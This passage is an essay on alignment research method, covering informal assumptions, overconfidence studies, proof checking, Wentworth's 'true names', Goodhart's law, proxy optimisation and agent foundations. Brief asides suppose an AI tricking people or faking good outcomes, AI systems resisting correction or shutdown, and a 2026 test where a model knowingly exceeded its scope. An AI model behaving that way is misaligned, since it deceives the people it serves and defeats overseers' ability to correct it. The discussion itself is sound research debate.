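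Thurston's description of communication fits less well with Shah's view that communication is where precision helps. Thurston says that one specialist can often explain the solution of a significant problem to another in minutes, with gestures, drawings and sound effects. Presenting the same proof to a group of specialists takes an hour, and writing it up takes 15 or 20 pages, which those specialists need hours or days to read. The written proof is the most formal of the three and the slowest to communicate, and it works for people who already know the field because they read between the lines.

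Communication breaks down outside the subfield. Thurston says that most of the audience at an average mathematics talk gets little from it, and that patterns of formulas which specialists recognise as idioms can mislead everyone else. People who share a background can therefore talk loosely without much risk, but when they don't share one, neither loose talk nor formulas alone will be enough. After the session where he made his assumption, Krueger said that the participants had shared less background than he expected. He had been thinking of debate in terms of complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, while Armstrong had been thinking about how an AI might trick people.

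Thurston also describes how a group of mathematicians can keep a set of ideas alive for years although their papers are more formal than their thinking. Newcomers then take the papers more literally, and the formalism gradually displaces the other ways of thinking. An informal assumption in alignment could lead to the opposite problem, where later readers learn the word "solved" without the thinking behind it.

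### Armstrong's answer

Armstrong replied to Shah that it depends on the individual. Before he had worked out the argument in his post, he sometimes assumed that the problem of human values was solved, "in an unrigorous and mentally misleading way". He did this in his own thinking, so communication wasn't the problem.

Krueger similarly said the discussion made him consider that he had been implicitly assuming some idealised decision process whose output counts as "what we want". He added that such an assumption seemed hard to avoid.

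These reports come from two people, and Shah's comes from one. All three could be accurate, because people may differ, and the same person may know some of their assumptions better than others. Introspection can't settle how often each case occurs, since someone with a misleading model may feel as confident as someone with a good one. But psychologists have studied the closely related question of whether people who feel they understand something can explain it when asked.

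### Whether people know what they know

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people how well they understood everyday devices. In their first study, 16 Yale graduate students learned to use a seven-point scale and then rated their understanding of 48 items. For a few of these, such as a zip, a flush toilet or a helicopter, each student then wrote a detailed step-by-step account of how the device works and rated their understanding again. Next, they tried to answer a question that tested whether they really understood the device, such as how a helicopter changes from hovering to forward flight, and gave another rating.

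The students' ratings fell after they tried to explain the devices, and the diagnostic questions exposed further gaps. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence an illusion of explanatory depth. They also found it among undergraduates at Yale and at a less selective university, so it wasn't limited to Yale's graduate students.

The illusion was much weaker for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and almost absent for procedures people could carry out or the plots of films they had seen. Rozenblit and Keil explain the illusion partly by saying that people mistake what they can see for what they know. Someone looking at a zip can work out a good deal of how it operates, and doesn't notice that they are getting the information by looking. People also rarely have to explain mechanisms, so they get little practice at finding the gaps in their explanations.

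Later experiments extended the result to subjects closer to alignment. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013) found that people rated their understanding of policies lower after trying to explain how the policies would work. They also reported that explaining made people's political positions more moderate. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) repeated the key experiments with larger samples and preregistered plans. Self-rated understanding fell again, but positions didn't become more moderate. The drop in self-rated understanding is therefore the better-supported finding, and it is the one that bears on Armstrong's answer.

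These experiments concern private thought, since the participants misjudged their own knowledge before anyone could misunderstand them. But they don't quite test Shah's claim. He said that he could tell whether a given problem fell under his assumption, not that he could explain how value learning would work. That is more like answering the question about the helicopter than like writing the full explanation. It differs from both because a student can be wrong about how helicopters fly, whereas the person who makes an assumption decides what it covers.

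Anyone asked whether their assumption covers manipulation can give an answer, even if they have to make it up on the spot. But if that answer wasn't already guiding their reasoning, they may have switched between the strong and weak readings of the assumption without noticing.

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) reports an experiment that shows how easily people supply such answers. Participants rated their agreement with statements about moral principles and current controversies in a paper survey. A concealed slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings in place, so that someone who had agreed with a statement now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. When the experimenters asked participants to discuss their answers, 69 per cent failed to notice at least one of the two changes, and many argued fluently for the position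 they had just rejected. A fluent answer about what one assumed is therefore weak evidence that one had assumed it all along. However, the participants were members of the public, and a researcher who has worked with an assumption for months may be harder to fool.

### Whether speakers know when they are understood

The evidence on communication is more favourable to Shah, since it supports the part of his view that Armstrong shares. For her Stanford doctoral dissertation, Elizabeth Newton (1990) asked people to tap the rhythms of well-known songs on a table while a listener tried to name them. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half the songs, but they recognised only 3 out of 120, or 2.5 per cent. As they tapped, the tappers could hear the tune in their heads, and they found it hard to imagine hearing only the knocks.

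Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly (2002), in *Speakers' Overestimation of Their Effectiveness*, used spoken sentences instead of knocks. Speakers read out ambiguous sentences such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", trying to convey either that Angela used the gun or that the man was carrying it. They thought listeners had understood them 72 per cent of the time, but listeners had understood 61 per cent of the time. Speakers believed they had been understood in 46 per cent of the cases where listeners misunderstood, but doubted it in only 12 per cent of the cases where listeners understood.

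Other researchers found the same overconfidence in different settings. Justin Kruger and colleagues (2005) asked people to convey sarcastic and sincere statements by email or by voice. Participants expected recipients to tell the two apart 78 per cent of the time in either medium. Recipients managed 73 per cent by voice but only 56 per cent by email, barely better than chance. Kenneth Savitsky and colleagues (2011) found that people overestimated how well they had communicated, and did so more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger. That result is a warning for small research communities, where people often assume that longtime colleagues will know what they mean.

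None of this shows that speakers are confused about their own meaning. Newton's tappers knew which song they were tapping, and Keysar and Henly told their speakers which meaning to convey. The tapping study is therefore not evidence against Shah's habit of thinking with rough assumptions, although people could fairly cite it against publishing them.

The communication experiments probably apply to experts at least as much as to anyone else, because experts know more that their listeners don't. The evidence on private thought is mixed. Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, found that better-educated people judged their ability to explain everyday topics fairly accurately, but overestimated how well they could explain topics from the subject they had studied at university. This seemed to be mainly because they had forgotten a good deal of detail without realising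 it.

No experiment described here tested alignment researchers on their own assumptions. Graduates recalling their degrees differ from working researchers, who use their knowledge daily and have colleagues to correct them. Working experts probably know the parts of an assumption that they use often and overrate their grasp of the rest. Someone studying debate, for example, will have thought a lot about whether the judge is reliable, but perhaps not at all about whether the definition of human values covers people who haven't been born.

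### Two mathematicians check their own work

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, described a case in which experts' confidence in a proof was misplaced. In the early 1990s he wrote a paper that became part of the basis for his later work on motivic cohomology, a tool for studying the shapes that equations define. Groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it. Voevodsky discovered that the proof of a key lemma was wrong only when he lectured on the material in 1999 and 2000, while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. The lemma couldn't be saved as stated, but he found a weaker and more complicated one that was enough for all the applications.

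Another of Voevodsky's errors lasted longer. In 1989 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about using certain algebraic structures to describe spaces. In 1998 Carlos Simpson circulated an argument that implied the theorem was false, but Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Voevodsky remained sure they were right until the autumn of 2013.

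The first case could count in Shah's favour, because Voevodsky's sense of how the theory fitted together was sounder than one of his lemmas. In the second case, the main result was false and discussion between two experts had only reinforced the mistake, so it can't support Shah's view. Voevodsky had written both proofs to the normal standard of his field, so neither error was simply a failure to be precise. Deligne exposed the first error by going through the argument one step at a time, and Voevodsky concluded that he needed computers to check his proofs.

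Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, asked for help before anyone had found a mistake in his proof. In December 2020 he published a challenge to formalise a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved about liquid vector spaces, part of a new framework for combining geometry with analysis. He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof. He and Clausen eventually wrote it down, but he still had small doubts and thought nobody else had dared to go through the details. He wanted to be certain because he considered the theorem so important.

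Johan Commelin led a team that translated the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It took them about six months to verify the part that worried Scholze most, and they finished the whole theorem in July 2022. The proof was essentially right, so Scholze's intuition had been good, and he had also judged well where it might fail.

Making the proof completely explicit also helped him understand his own theorem. When he issued the challenge, he had a proof on paper but didn't understand why the argument had to leave the real numbers for a more complicated system. To formalise one step, the team had to build up a good deal of convex geometry, the study of shapes without dents. This made him realise that the key move was to turn a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about integers.

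Scholze did what Shah recommends up to a point, since he formalised the argument only once he had something worth checking. But his experience suggests that researchers can learn some of what they hope to learn by intuition only after the tedious work of formalising. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports a 2026 talk in which Tao raised a related difficulty. He said that AI systems are now pretty good at producing and checking proofs, but people still have to evaluate and explain the results, and some of these proofs run to 100,000 lines. Machine checking is also getting easier, so a researcher may soon have a verified argument before anyone has an intuition about it, and will then have to work to understand it.

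### Ten questions to ask alone

Neither Scholze's method nor Deligne's patience is practical for every passing assumption, and Shah is right that precision costs effort. There is a cheaper check, though, which tests the very ability he claims to have. Before using an assumption, a researcher can write down ten yes-or-no questions about what it covers and try to answer them. For "assume value learning is solved", the list might be:

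- If an AI talks someone into new values, does the solution count the new ones?
- Can it tell what people want from the mistakes they make?
- Does it give an answer when two people want incompatible things?
- Does it take account of people who haven't been born?
- Does it work in situations that nobody has yet imagined?
- Does it answer quickly enough for a machine to use while acting?
- Can a person check whether an answer is right?
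- Does it stay accurate when a far more capable system searches for the outcomes it scores highest?
- Does the assumption include a machine that acts on the answers?
- If all of this is granted, is the thing I want to show still in doubt?

"No" is an acceptable answer to any of the first nine questions, because an assumption doesn't have to cover everything. A "no" to the last means that the assumption already contains the conclusion. The questions to look for are the ones the researcher hasn't decided how to answer. Under the stopping rule, they can carry on, as Shah would, if the argument reaches the same conclusion with either answer. Otherwise, they have been relying on something they hadn't decided.

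People easily invent answers, so it helps to write a short reason beside each one, put the list away, and answer the questions again a week later without looking at the first answers. A changed answer is a better sign of a problem than a feeling of doubt. Researchers also tend to ask about cases they have already considered, so a few of the questions should come from a colleague or from published objections to similar assumptions. Someone who answers all ten the same way both times has some evidence that Shah's description fits them, at least for that assumption.

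## The view that alignment needs correct mathematical definitions

Armstrong was willing to state assumptions in plain words, as long as the words settled every case relevant to the argument. Other researchers think this isn't enough for a definition that a powerful machine will act on, because the machine may find cases that nobody has listed. Congress could limit a landowner's airspace without thinking about kites, since a court could deal with them later. But people might not be able to correct a faulty definition of what they want after a superintelligent machine has acted on it.

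These researchers therefore want mathematical definitions, so that they can prove things about cases they haven't imagined. They don't think every such definition is adequate.

### MIRI's path through mathematics

*From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 essay for MIRI, describes how a question can pass through the three stages in its title. For centuries philosophers wondered how anyone could learn what causes what, and gradually sharpened ideas such as probability and correlation. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that one can sometimes infer causes from data without an experiment. Engineers then wrote software that does so in seconds.

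MIRI hoped to take the problem of safe AI along the same path. One part of that problem is how a machine could stay stable while rewriting its own code. By 2013 researchers had turned toy versions of two pieces of this into mathematical problems. MIRI presented them as a way to gain insight, and didn't claim anyone had solved the original philosophical problem.

Muehlhauser thought participants in MIRI's workshops had got further with "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's idea that players who know they reason alike should cooperate because they will all make the same choice. But he wrote only that they seemed to have turned it into mathematics. He thought people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving anything out.

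One of his examples was the claim that Solomonoff induction solves the problem of inductive inference. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that weighs every computable explanation of the data and favours the shorter ones. It requires unlimited computing power and a predictor that is outside the world it predicts. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the obstacles for agents that have limited computing power and are part of the world they predict. Such an agent has to fit its model of the world inside that world and reason about itself as a physical object whose parts can change or work against one another.

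### Goodhart's law

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth, who studies abstraction, argues for correct definitions. He starts from a deliberately bad plan, in which people label outcomes as good or bad and engineers train an AI to pursue the good ones. People will sometimes label bad outcomes as good, so the AI will learn to pursue what looks good to them. The AI may also learn a goal that matches the labels during training but not elsewhere. For example, evolution selected humans for having offspring, but humans invented condoms to prevent pregnancy.

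Neither problem has to be serious at first, because things that look good to people usually are good. Wentworth expects the trouble to come from Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A machine that optimised hard for looking good might build a world that only looks good, perhaps with nobody left alive in it.

He illustrates the law with a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, it produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, it produced nails like lumps of steel. Both targets were precise, but neither matched what the planners wanted.

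Wentworth thinks a few concepts have a "true name", a mathematical definition that still captures the concept when something optimises hard against it. He disagrees with the many people who conclude that every measure is an imperfect proxy and that nobody can escape Goodhart's law. He thinks alignment researchers should look for the true names of the concepts they rely on.

Wentworth admits that people sometimes manage without a true name. Markets produced decent nails through competition and reputation long before anyone had a robust mathematical theory of either. The one-time pad, a cipher whose random key is as long as the message, seemed obviously secure before anyone could prove it. But people also got markets and ciphers wrong repeatedly, often with disastrous results. Wentworth worries that a badly aligned AI would look fine at first, so people without a true name would discover their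 mistake too late.

One reader thought Wentworth had left out the middle ground between getting alignment by luck and needing true names. How good the definitions must be may depend on how strongly training pushes AI systems away from accepting correction, and on how capable the systems are when that push begins. If the push is weak, ordinary oversight may be enough. Nobody knows how strong it will be, so Wentworth's argument supports the claim that we might need true names better than the claim that we do need them.

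### Zero correlation and 0.918 bits

Wentworth's main example of a true name is mutual information, Claude Shannon's measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose engineers are building secure equipment that leaks a radio signal. They make sure the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, but an adversary still recovers some of the secrets with more complicated statistics.

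A small case shows how this can happen. Let the secret X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and suppose the equipment leaks Y = X². The correlation is zero if the covariance is zero, and the covariance is

Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X] · E[Y]

where E means the average. Here XY = X³, which equals X for all three values. E[XY] and E[X] are therefore both 0, and so is the correlation. But an eavesdropper who sees Y = 0 knows that X is 0, and one who sees Y = 1 knows that it isn't. With Y, the eavesdropper can guess X correctly two times in three, compared with one in three without it.

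Mutual information is the amount of uncertainty about X that learning Y removes on average. The uncertainty about a quantity whose values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ), measured in bits. Three equally likely values give log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. If Y turns out to be 0, no uncertainty about X remains. If Y turns out to be 1, which happens two-thirds of the time, X could equally well be −1 or 1, which is one bit. The average remaining uncertainty is two-thirds of a bit, so

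I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) ≈ 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits

According to a Carnegie Mellon University lecture, mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only if the two variables are statistically independent. In that case, an eavesdropper can learn nothing about X from Y, however clever they are.

The engineers could have caught this leak by adding to their original test a requirement that X² be uncorrelated with Y, and then added the same requirement for sin X and other functions. One commenter pointed out that requiring every function of X to be uncorrelated with every function of Y would mean requiring exactly zero mutual information.

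### Arguments that single out a formula

Correlation and mutual information are equally rigorous, so rigour can't explain why only correlation failed. Wentworth's explanation is that correlation is an ad-hoc definition of information: it has some sensible properties, but no argument singles it out. The squared correlation is zero whenever X and Y are independent, and it is one only when knowing X is enough to know Y. But the squared correlation of eˣ and eʸ has both properties too, so they give no reason to prefer the original formula.

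Shannon's argument leaves no such choice, because it requires mutual information to be the average number of bits a sender saves when describing X to someone who already knows Y. Apart from a couple of approximations, this requirement determines the formula. In the example above, the description takes 1.585 bits for a listener who knows nothing and 0.667 for one who knows Y.

In an analogy that Wentworth credits to the alignment researcher Adam Shimi, intuitive arguments are like equations and a definition is like their solution. If the equations have only one solution, any further property we expect of the concept either follows from that definition or was a mistake in our intuition. If they have many, we have little reason to expect the one we picked to have the further property, such as keeping messages secret. *Math That Clicks* recommends a related check, that a reader should be able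 to recover the concept from the mathematics as well as the mathematics from the concept.

One reader gave variance as an example of a formula that looks ad hoc, because it measures spread by averaging the squared distance from the mean instead of the distance itself. Others answered that the variances of independent quantities add up, and that the variance of each copy determines how spread out the total of many independent copies will be. The formula looks arbitrary if we only want some measure of spread, but its use in describing sums singles it out. So someone can call a definition ad hoc simply because they haven't seen the argument for it.

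Another reader asked why there should be only one right formula. Wentworth replied that the arguments needn't always pick out a single answer, just as one equation can describe every point on a circle. If a concept is vague, its definition can be vague in the same way, for example by using probabilities. The definition needs to match the concept without including an arbitrary choice.

But a concept may also need different formulas for different purposes. Suppose someone wants to know a number between 1 and 10. Learning whether it is even and learning whether it is above five each provide one bit of information. The second fact is far more useful if they only need a rough number, for example to choose a ladder. Wentworth thought mutual information could handle this, because the rough height of a wall affects many distant things, such as its shadow and whether a bookcase will fit, while whether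 the number of bricks is odd or even affects almost nothing. A commenter objected that which facts matter also depends on what people want and what they can work out. A superintelligent machine might trace the effects of one extra brick a long way.

### Links that nobody can use

The strongest objection to Wentworth's example was that mutual information counts links that no agent with limited computing power could find. A cryptographic hash function scrambles a number into a string from which nobody can feasibly recover the number. Suppose someone picks a random number X, computes the hashes of X and X + 1, and then deletes X. The two strings have high mutual information, because someone with unlimited computing power could try every possible X until one produced the first string, and then compute the second. The strings still look unrelated to anyone with a real computer.

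The usual meaning of information lies somewhere between the two measures, because correlation misses links that an adversary could use, while mutual information includes links that nobody could use. The commenter concluded that people should keep track of which way a formal definition errs. For engineers who want to keep a secret, mutual information errs on the safe side, although a test based on it is stricter than they need. Most modern encryption would fail that test, because it relies on problems that are too hard to solve in practice, not on the absence of information. For someone measuring how much a message conveys, the error is dangerous, because a channel that hashed everything could score well and be useless.

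So mutual information is a good candidate for the true name of what an unlimited eavesdropper could learn, but a worse one for what a person or machine could learn in practice. The commenter suggested that a newer measure, epiplexity, might be meant for the practical case, but hadn't yet read the paper about it.

A different critic objected that engineers can never confirm zero mutual information in real equipment, because they have only a finite sample of its behaviour. For example, two unconnected coins flipped three times each might both land heads, heads, tails, and an estimate based only on those flips would put their mutual information at 0.918 bits. Engineers also have to test the right signals together, because a device's electricity use and radio emissions might each reveal nothing about its secret key on their own but reveal it when combined.

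A reader who partly defended Wentworth conceded that engineers with a true name can still overlook an output, such as the vibrations of the equipment. But the true name does protect them from overlooking some way of exploiting the outputs they know about. They get a proof that holds under stated assumptions, and if something goes wrong they know to check those assumptions. The advantage for alignment is real but limited, since a superintelligent machine might well find an output that nobody had modelled.

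### Generalisation, not approximation

Wentworth originally described a true name as "sufficiently precise". A reader who mostly agreed with his essay doubted that precision was the feature that mattered, because precision in one sense is the opposite of generality, and true names seem unusually general. Wentworth accepted the criticism and changed "precise" to "robust". The reader thought robustness was closer, but more a consequence of having the true name than an account of what a true name is. Wentworth basically agreed with that too.

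He gave a more exact account in his reply to the critic who had objected that nobody can measure zero mutual information. Goodhart's law, he wrote, is a problem of generalisation and not of approximation. Let u be the true utility of each option and u′ the proxy, and suppose that for every option the two differ by at most e. Let a be the option with the highest proxy score and b the option that is truly best. Then

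u(a) ≥ u′(a) − e ≥ u′(b) − e ≥ u(b) − 2e

The first and last steps hold because the proxy is never off by more than e, and the middle step holds because no option has a higher proxy score than a. Maximising the proxy therefore loses at most 2e. Suppose a proxy is always within 1 point of the truth on a scale of 100. In the worst case, the best option is worth 80 but scores 79, and another option worth 78 also scores 79. A machine that picks the second option loses 2 points.

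The proof doesn't depend on how powerful the optimiser is, so a proxy would be safe even for a superintelligent machine if it were at most slightly inaccurate for every option the machine could choose. Real proxies don't meet this condition, because people choose them for working on the options they have already seen. The number of nails a factory makes is a fair guide to its usefulness if all factories make ordinary nails, but a terrible one if a factory can make tiny nails. A stronger optimiser can reach more options and looks for those with high proxy scores, which tend to include the ones the proxy overrates most.

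The critic wasn't satisfied, because a finite sample doesn't establish even an approximate value for mutual information. The bound gives a condition that would make a proxy safe, but we would still need some way to show that a particular proxy is within e of the truth in situations nobody has seen.

### Proxies that leave something out

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth examines proxies that fail this condition in a common way, by ignoring some of the things that matter. He builds on a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which true utility depends on every feature of the world, the proxy depends on only some of them, and every feature uses up limited resources.

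Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximising such a proxy eventually pushes every omitted feature down to its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it without affecting the proxy and spend the freed resources on a feature the proxy counts. For example, a university department that rewards only the number of papers will eventually stop spending effort on making them significant.

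In Neth's worked example, people care about happiness x and beauty y, and true utility is x + y. Resources limit them to states where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and neither feature is negative. The best they can do is about 3.32 of each, for a total of about 6.64. If they start with 3 of each and maximise happiness alone, they get about 4.25 happiness and no beauty, so their total falls from 6 to about 4.25. But if they start with 2 of each, the same policy raises their total slightly, from 4 to about 4.25.

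Wentworth's bound holds here, but it isn't very reassuring. Adding a constant to a proxy doesn't change which option scores highest, so we can add 2.125 to happiness. Beauty ranges from 0 to about 4.25, so the adjusted proxy is always within about 2.125 of true utility. The bound therefore allows a loss of up to about 4.25, which is most of the 6.64 available, although the actual loss is about 2.39.

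Neth's main contribution is a condition under which maximising a proxy ends up worse than doing nothing. This happens if the proxy omits some feature that is now above its minimum, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. He finds this condition plausible whenever a proxy omits something that contributes a lot to how good things are. The result applies only in the long run. A proxy can be useful for a while before it fails, and the result doesn't establish how soon the harm would begin.

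Neth's argument supports Wentworth's fear of hard optimisation, but it gives less support to the search for a complete definition of human values. Neth thinks a utility function that captures everything people care about is usually too complicated to write down, and one narrow enough to write down will usually fail as a proxy. One remedy he considers is to stop optimising when things start getting worse, then look for a better proxy. This needs much less mathematics than a true name does, but someone has to notice that things are getting worse, and the machine has to let itself be switched off. Neth regards noticing the failure as a hard problem in itself, and Wentworth argues for true names largely because he fears nobody will notice in time.

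Wentworth also thinks researchers might find the true name of a "pointer" to human values, a process that would generate the right definition, instead of writing the values down directly. His analogy is a competitive market with reliable reputations, which produces useful nails although nobody in it has defined a useful nail. Some readers doubted that any such process could be simple. They argued that people's preferences are inconsistent and easy to manipulate, so someone has to decide which of them count, and that this decision itself depends on messy human preferences. Wentworth replied that things with simple true names also look messy until someone finds the name.

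### From apples to agents

The search for true names tends to lead away from human values and towards more basic concepts. Wentworth wrote a dialogue to explain why. In it, a philosopher starts to ask about Alice and Bob, who both want the same apple, and a researcher interrupts to ask what "want" means. The philosopher suggests a utility function, and the researcher asks what its inputs are. They are variables in Alice's model of the world, which raises the question of what makes one of those variables correspond to an actual apple, and not just to Alice's impression of one.

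A reader found the researcher pedantic, since a short program could record who owns the apple. That would probably be enough to answer the philosopher's question, but not to guide a machine told to give Alice what she wants, because it might be easier to convince her that she had an apple than to give her one.

Wentworth also thinks researchers can check a definition by how it relates to other definitions. Someone looking for the true name of force in 1665 would have needed mass and acceleration too, because the main reason to trust the modern definition of force is the reliable relationship among the three. He thinks the real test of a true name is to show, mathematically and empirically, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

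### Altair and his critics

Agent foundations is the study of what agents are and how to define them mathematically. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) described his work in this field as not really mathematics and not really science. He wants to understand something real, whereas mathematicians can study any consistent set of axioms. But he spends his time reading mathematics books and trying to prove theorems, rather than observing what he studies as scientists usually do. When people ask what experiments he plans to run, he feels as if they had asked why he hasn't built a prototype.

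In August 2025, Altair gave several reasons for not running experiments. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist, and he thinks creating them would by default be fatally dangerous. He also thought existing AI models didn't show the phenomenon he was interested in. That claim is harder to maintain after the 2026 tests in which GPT-6 Astra sometimes knowingly exceeded its scope. His main reason doesn't depend on what current models do. He believes people already have the information they need about agents and lack only an understanding of it. He compares the field to the theory of computation, which Turing and others worked out before anyone had built a modern computer.

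In a reply to *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, one writer argued more bluntly that nobody can do empirical work on superintelligence before it exists, and doubted that anyone could usefully experiment on it once it does.

An anonymous critic commented on Altair's post that computation might just be an intuitive concept that happened to be unusually easy to formalise. Many other concepts make sense intuitively, but nobody has managed to formalise them well. Comparing agency to computation assumes that agency is also easy to formalise, which is what Altair needed to show.

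The critic also thought that people remember the elegant mathematics that later turned out to describe the world, and don't hear about the much larger amount that never did. Einstein's confidence in his theory before anyone had tested it is memorable, but the critic didn't think most of science had worked that way.

The critic also objected that Altair did have something to test his ideas on. Humans are somewhat agentic and somewhat aligned with one another, and language models are easy to experiment on. If a theory of agency yields no predictions about either, the critic saw no reason to trust its predictions about the first very powerful AI. The critic wanted to know in which respects people and machines behave like agents, and didn't see how anyone could find out without observing them.

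Another commenter defended Altair by listing concepts that came largely from thinking, including information theory, Turing machines and several of Einstein's and Galileo's ideas. The commenter added that most experiments fail too, so a low success rate doesn't rule out an approach whose few successes are extremely valuable. The critic replied that such ideas succeeded only because scientists went on to test and correct them. That is a good answer for the ideas from physics, but it is less convincing for information theory and Turing machines, which Altair's work resembles most and whose definitions needed much less correction from experiments.

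Altair replied that the critic had read him too broadly. He meant that he saw no reason to run machine learning code, not that he avoided all contact with reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions match the world, and he intends to look for applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After more than three years he didn't have one yet, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more.

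Later in the discussion of *Agent foundations*, a commenter compared the field to string theory, which critics say makes no currently testable predictions. Altair said he wanted a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and the commenter asked to see some. Another researcher said he had predicted that language models, without extra training, would approximate Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction reasonably well. He reported that they apparently do, though he described the evidence as very loose. The prediction is more about learning than agency, but it shows that people in this field can test some of their ideas on existing models.

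A more sympathetic reader wasn't sure that agency resembles computation. It might be more like complex systems, where researchers can prove some neat results but have to observe or simulate much of the behaviour.

By June 2026 the debate had turned to whether any compromise was possible. One writer called it meaningless to say that agent foundations needs "more empirical grounding". The writer's reasoning was that either future textbooks will contain a self-contained body of concepts and proofs about agency, and the field doesn't need experiments, or they won't, and there is no such field. But even if such textbooks are possible, researchers today don't know which definitions belong in them, and experiments could help rule out some of the wrong ones. Wentworth's own test for a true name uses empirical evidence as well as proof.

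## The view that early formalisation misleads

A researcher can also define a concept mathematically too soon. In August 2021, Adam Shimi warned his colleagues about this, partly because he kept doing it himself. He was writing about deconfusion, which means making a muddled concept clear enough to reason with, whether or not this produces any mathematics. The reference page *Deconfusion* quotes MIRI's description of the aim as thinking about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

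Shimi imagines a researcher whose argument made perfect sense until a colleague found a weak step in it, or until people disagreed about the terms and the point became trivially right or trivially wrong. The researcher remembers studying theoretical computer science, where they could check an answer systematically. They decide they should have formalised everything from the start, and fill their notebook with equations.

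Shimi considers formalisation an invaluable tool, but he thinks formalising early is a trap. He objects to the belief, often unconscious, that only the mathematics matters and that one should get to it as fast as possible.

### Shimi's two traps

He calls the first trap obsessive formalisation. A researcher rushes out an ad-hoc definition and then studies its properties. They are so relieved to have a problem that obeys the rules of mathematics that they don't check thoroughly whether the definition fits the original concept. They may then prove correct results about the definition and learn nothing about the concept.

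Shimi had done this with goal-directedness, roughly the extent to which a system's behaviour aims at some end. He proposed a set of statistics about behaviour that he hoped would capture it. Wentworth pointed out the problem, and their discussion pushed Wentworth to write about the dangers of ad-hoc definitions. Shimi had also written a post arguing that he didn't really need to look at what people wanted the concept for. He later decided this was wrong, because the intended uses constrain the definition. He recommends not getting attached to any formula and continuing to look for cases where it fails, which he admits is very hard.

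The second trap is to judge a definition by mathematicians' standards. Mathematicians enjoy complex objects, but Shimi found that most successful clarifications needed only simple tools such as graphs, probability distributions and a little geometry. Advanced mathematics may help later, when someone studies the finished definition, much as number theorists use complex analysis to prove simple statements about whole numbers. Mathematicians also prize elegance, but Shimi faults an elegant model if it loses a crucial detail of the concept. They value generality too, but Shimi sees no need to work out the exact axioms under which a definition would hold in stranger spaces if only Euclidean space will ever come up. He thought researchers seldom made this last mistake in published work, but that the standard misled newcomers into believing they had to be able to tackle the most general questions.

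He expected his advice to harm readers from philosophy and from social sciences other than economics. Formalisation is rare or frowned upon in those fields, so these readers are already suspicious of it, and he encouraged them to build more mathematical models.

### What the aim had been

Later that month Shimi repeated the warning in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021), this time against MIRI's essay on turning philosophy into mathematics. He wrote that hardly anyone in the field still hoped to formalise all of philosophy and then implement the result. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the essay had never proposed this, and that its main example, Judea Pearl's work on causation, was a case of deconfusion rather than of "merely formalizing" something.

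Bensinger said MIRI's mathematical research had always aimed at deconfusion, though he agreed that MIRI had done a terrible job of explaining this. He said the researchers had tried to sketch how to align an AI and had immediately run into silly-looking problems, such as how a system should reason about itself, which they wanted to get out of the way before returning to the sketch. He didn't expect the eventual solution to look like decision theory. But he thought people confused about such basic things were badly placed to find a solution, just as someone who didn't know whether a computer could play perfect chess even in principle would be badly placed to design a chess program.

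Shimi accepted the correction and admitted to exaggerating. He still thought the impression had done damage, because he and several people he mentored had concluded from MIRI's work that they needed extremely advanced mathematics to contribute at all. By the end, he and Bensinger agreed that the mathematics was a means of getting clearer about something else. They still disagreed, mostly about what MIRI had led people to believe.

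### Formalising as a test of understanding

A commenter on Shimi's original post defended formalisms that look premature. The commenter argued that if someone has really stopped being confused about a concept, formalising it shouldn't take much more effort, and if they can't do it, they may be less clear than they think. The commenter compared this to writing a computer program that has a given property, which tests whether you understand the property even if the program does nothing useful. On this view, productive research will leave behind many formulas that look unnecessary to outsiders.

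Shimi agreed with almost all of this. He accepted that someone who had completely clarified a concept should be able to write it down mathematically, but he pointed out that partial clarity is enough for many purposes. Alignment researchers get a lot of use out of concepts that nobody has fully formalised, such as deception.

The test is also more reliable when someone fails it. A person who can't write the program learns that something is missing, but writing it shows only that they understand what the program does, which may not be the concept they had in mind. The commenter thought that when a concept is fully clear, anyone can see that the formalism contains its essence. Shimi presumably thought something similar about his statistics of goal-directedness until Wentworth read them.

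### Three uses and a few examples

Wentworth guards against this by trying a definition on several uses. He suggests starting with one, because the important constraints are easier to see in a particular context, and then applying the result to others. He doesn't expect to clarify a concept well with fewer than three, and compares the process to locating a point on a map by triangulation. When a reader asked how to choose the uses, he said he looks for ones that feel as different from one another as possible while still seeming to involve the same phenomenon. He stressed that the second and third can't be put off indefinitely. For example, someone who had tried mutual information only on leaking equipment would have had no reason to suspect that it is a poor measure of what a message conveys.

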